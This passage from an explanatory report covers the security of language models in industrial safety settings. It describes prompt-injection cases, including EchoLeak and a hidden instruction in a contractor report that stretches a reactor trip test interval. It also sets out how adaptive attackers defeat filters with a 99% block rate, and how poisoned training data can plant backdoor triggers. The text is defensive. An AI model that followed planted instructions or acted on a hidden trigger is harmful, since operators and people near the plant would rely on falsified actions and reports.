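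Developers have tried to add the missing distinction by training models to prioritise the user's instructions, marking outside text with special labels, or using a detector to look for attacks. David C accepts that some of these methods make attacks harder, but they all impose a boundary that the technology itself lacks. He thinks there is a good chance that nobody will ever prevent prompt injection as completely as parameterised queries prevent SQL injection.

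David C prefers to call a language model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program with special access that an outsider tricks into using that access for them. Engineers can usually correct a conventional program with this flaw. With a language model, he recommends that they assume someone will eventually trick it, and ask what the worst outcome would be if the attacker had direct access to the model's tools. If a company can't tolerate the risk that remains after adding protections, a language model may be the wrong choice for the job.

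Qi and colleagues describe EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot that became public in 2025. A specially written email could make the assistant expose sensitive data without the user clicking on anything. The weakness has since been patched, which shows that companies can close particular routes of attack, but the model still cannot separate instructions from data.

Prompt injection could affect a safety system without anyone breaking into the system's computer. Suppose the chemical reactor's owner uses a language model to read contractors' reports and schedule maintenance, and a hidden sentence in one report causes the model to schedule tests of the reactor's trip every two years instead of every year. At that interval, the trip no longer meets its target, but it will still pass its next test if no fault has developed.

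### What a block rate measures

A company that sells a filter against prompt injection might report that the filter blocks 99% of attacks. That figure is for the attacks on the company's test list. It doesn't apply to real attackers, who look for attacks that work instead of picking from the list at random.

If each different wording an attacker tries has an independent 1% chance of getting past a filter, the attacker has a 63% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts and a 95% chance in 300. Once a wording works, the attacker can reuse it and may succeed nearly every time, so a filter that blocks 99% of attempts could block hardly any of the attacks that follow. A skilled attacker would do better than this calculation suggests, because each failure may reveal something about the filter.

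The formula for estimating a failure rate from tests works only if the tests resemble real demands. Unlike a runaway reaction, an attacker can look for the conditions in which a safeguard is weakest, so even 30,000 blocked attacks would not justify claiming a failure rate of one in 10,000. Yang's tests of fixed rules combined with a language-model judge have the same problem because they did not include an adaptive attacker. Such an attacker would look for a single action that passes both layers, so the defender could not rely on the layers' apparent independence.

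David C is particularly wary of filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can rephrase an instruction in endless ways. He also advises companies to distrust any product whose seller promises it will stop prompt injection.

Tests by skilled attackers who adapt to the defence are more informative. They can show that a system is vulnerable, but if the attackers fail, someone with more time or a better method might still succeed. ETSI recommends independent security testers with relevant skills. This helps a company choose testers, but the company still can't calculate a failure rate from their results.

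Companies can make the attacker's search slower and easier to notice. ETSI requires developers who offer a model to outside customers to apply controls against attacks, such as rate limits on requests. At ten attempts a day, the 300 attempts in the example would take a month. David C suggests watching for failed attempts to use tools, because attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works. These measures help less if the attacker can practise on a private copy of the same model, because the company can't see those attempts.

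### Poisoned training data

In data poisoning, an attacker alters the data a model learns from. The attacker may want to make the model generally worse or to plant a back door, a response that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. For example, a model that inspects welds might work normally except that it passes any weld whose image contains a certain mark. The developers' tests would not reveal this unless a test image contained the mark.

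Checking the training data helps, but few developers can check all of it. Suppose an attacker has planted 100 bad images among a million. If the developers inspect 1,000 images at random, they have about a 10% chance of seeing at least one bad image. They would need to inspect about 30,000 for a 95% chance, and they would also have to recognise the image as bad. ETSI concedes that developers will probably discover poisoned data only after training, "if at all".

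ETSI therefore requires developers to document where they got public training data. It recommends recording at least the source, such as a web page's address, and when they collected the data. If someone later reports that an attacker had altered a website, the developers can check whether they used data from it. The rule is sensible, but it depends on someone discovering and reporting the poisoning.

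A poisoned model is also harder to repair than an ordinary program. When a security bug is reported in a program, the developers correct the faulty lines and send out a patch, often within days. A poisoned model's behaviour comes from its weights rather than from lines of code they could correct, and deleting the bad examples from the dataset does not remove their influence on those weights. The developers can train the model further to suppress the behaviour, but this may not work, as Hubinger and colleagues' experiment showed.

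The most reliable way to fix a model trained on bad data is to retrain it on clean data, which can take a long time. ETSI recommends that developers treat a major update as a new version and repeat the security tests. For a component in a safety system, engineers would have to repeat much of the safety assessment as well. They could restore an earlier version in the meantime, but this helps only if that version was not trained on the same bad data.

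ETSI requires developers to provide security updates "where possible" and to have contingency plans for when they cannot. A plan might be to block the trigger before it reaches the model, restrict what the model does, or switch to a conventional system. Blocking works only if the developers have identified the trigger. The plant's operator is in a much better position if the conventional system is already installed and tested.

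Components that keep learning in service are the easiest to poison, because an attacker can feed them misleading data while they work. Bezombes and colleagues note that developers would have to check the data, reassess the risk and validate the component continuously, and perhaps recertify it. In 2023 researchers were still working out how to do this, which supports TR 5469's restriction on learning in service.

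### Keeping outside text away from the plan

Engineers can limit what hostile text can influence, even if nobody can make a language model reliably ignore it. David C recommends deterministic safeguards, which are conventional software that constrains the system's actions whatever the model produces. He credits Debenedetti and colleagues, at Google and the Swiss university ETH, with one of the first major publications on this approach. Their design, CaMeL, bases its plan only on the user's trusted request and tracks where each piece of data is allowed to go.

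The permission limits on software agents restrict which tools an agent can use. A design like CaMeL also restricts how outside text can affect the use of the permitted tools. Suppose an engineer asks an assistant to email a summary of the latest pump inspection to the maintenance manager. An assistant built on these two ideas could work as follows:

1. A planning model reads the engineer's request and nothing else. It writes a short program that fetches the report, summarises it, looks up the manager's address in the company directory and sends the email.
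2. Conventional software runs this program. For the summary, it passes the report to another language model that has no tools and can only return text.
3. The software labels each piece of data with its source and with the people who may receive it. The report is for employees only, so the summary gets the same label.
4. Before sending the email, the software checks the labels against the company's rules. The address came from the directory and belongs to an employee, so the email can go.

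If a contractor has hidden an instruction in the report telling the assistant to send the report to an outside address, the planning model never reads it, so it cannot add that step to the plan. The model that writes the summary may try to follow the instruction, but it cannot send anything. If the engineer had asked the assistant to use an address given in the report, the labels would show that the address came from a contractor, and the software could block the email or ask the engineer to confirm.

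This is similar to a parameterised query because the plan is complete before the outside text arrives. The software around the language model can separate instructions from data, which the model itself still cannot do. Engineers can specify and test the checks with ordinary methods. They can show that the email cannot go to an outsider even if they don't know how often attacks on the model succeed.

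The system cannot complete some tasks that an unrestricted assistant could. If the engineer asks it to do whatever the contractor's latest email requests, the planning model cannot write the steps without reading the email. The system must then refuse, ask a person to approve each step, or give up the protection. Frequent approval requests would bring back the problem of people approving them without reading. The system may also fail at simpler tasks if a document contains something the plan does not cover. How many tasks are lost depends on the work, so a company has to measure this on its own tasks.

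The protection covers the model's actions but not the truth of what it reports. Hidden text in the inspection report could make the model describe a worn bearing as sound in its summary. The email would go to the right person and break no rule, but its content would be dangerously false. An attacker can also influence any choice that the plan bases on outside text. If the plan is to bring an overhaul forward when the report mentions wear, hidden text could prevent that by making the model overlook the wear. The design also offers little protection against an authorised user with bad intentions or a mistake in the company's rules.

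David C also describes a simpler rule that emerged from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a language model processes information from someone, its privileges drop to those of that person. An assistant that reads a stranger's email would then have access only to what the stranger could use. A company can apply this rule without tracking individual pieces of data, but the assistant becomes less useful. For example, it could not read a customer's email and then look up the customer's order in a private database.

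Standards do not yet require these designs. ETSI's standard requires developers to give an AI system only the permissions it needs in other systems, but does not require them to keep outside text away from the part of the system that plans its actions. A company could therefore comply with the standard and still let an assistant choose its next action from text that includes a stranger's email.

### Language models in industrial control

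Operational technology is the equipment and software that control physical processes, such as the reactor's valves and sensors. In December 2025, agencies from seven countries, led by CISA and the Australian Cyber Security Centre, published voluntary guidance on AI in these systems. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) confirms that access control, auditing and encryption still apply, and lists AI-specific risks such as prompt injection. It also asks companies to check whether an established technology would meet their needs before they choose AI.

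The agencies advise that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these systems. The main reason they give is that a language model can invent plausible but false information. The possibility of manipulation strengthens their conclusion, because a model that is accurate on ordinary inputs may still give the answer an attacker wants.

The agencies are less strict about predictive models that do one job. They list uses for these models close to the machinery, such as detecting unusual readings or keeping a process in a known safe state. They expect language models to be mainly on business networks, perhaps working on data exported from the plant. For any AI that actively controls equipment, they want a person involved in the decisions, and they warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. They also want a failsafe that returns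 control to conventional automation or to a person, with set thresholds for when to switch.

CISA and its partners prefer designs in which the plant sends data out and the AI has no permanent connection back in. With a one-way link, a language model on the business network can analyse the reactor's temperature records but cannot send a command to the feed valve through that link, even if an attacker manipulates it through the text it reads. Some industrial devices now have AI built in and may need an internet connection, which would undermine this protection. The agencies therefore advise buyers to ask whether a device can work without one, and to keep control over switching its AI features on and off.

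The agencies also acknowledge that existing AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that AI may not meet the strict safety standards for industrial plants. But they underestimate the risk in their own example, an AI system that predicts generator failures 30 days in advance. The only risk they list is that the company might replace equipment too early. The system could also miss a failure, by mistake or because someone had manipulated its data, and leave the company running a generator that was about to break down.

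A one-way link would not prevent this, because people act on what the AI recommends. If a maintenance manager reads a false report that a pump is sound and cancels its overhaul, the attacker has affected the plant through the manager. The agencies advise companies to train staff to check the AI's output by other means, including vibration and temperature sensors, voltage readings and their own senses, and to make sure staff know what to do when the output is wrong.
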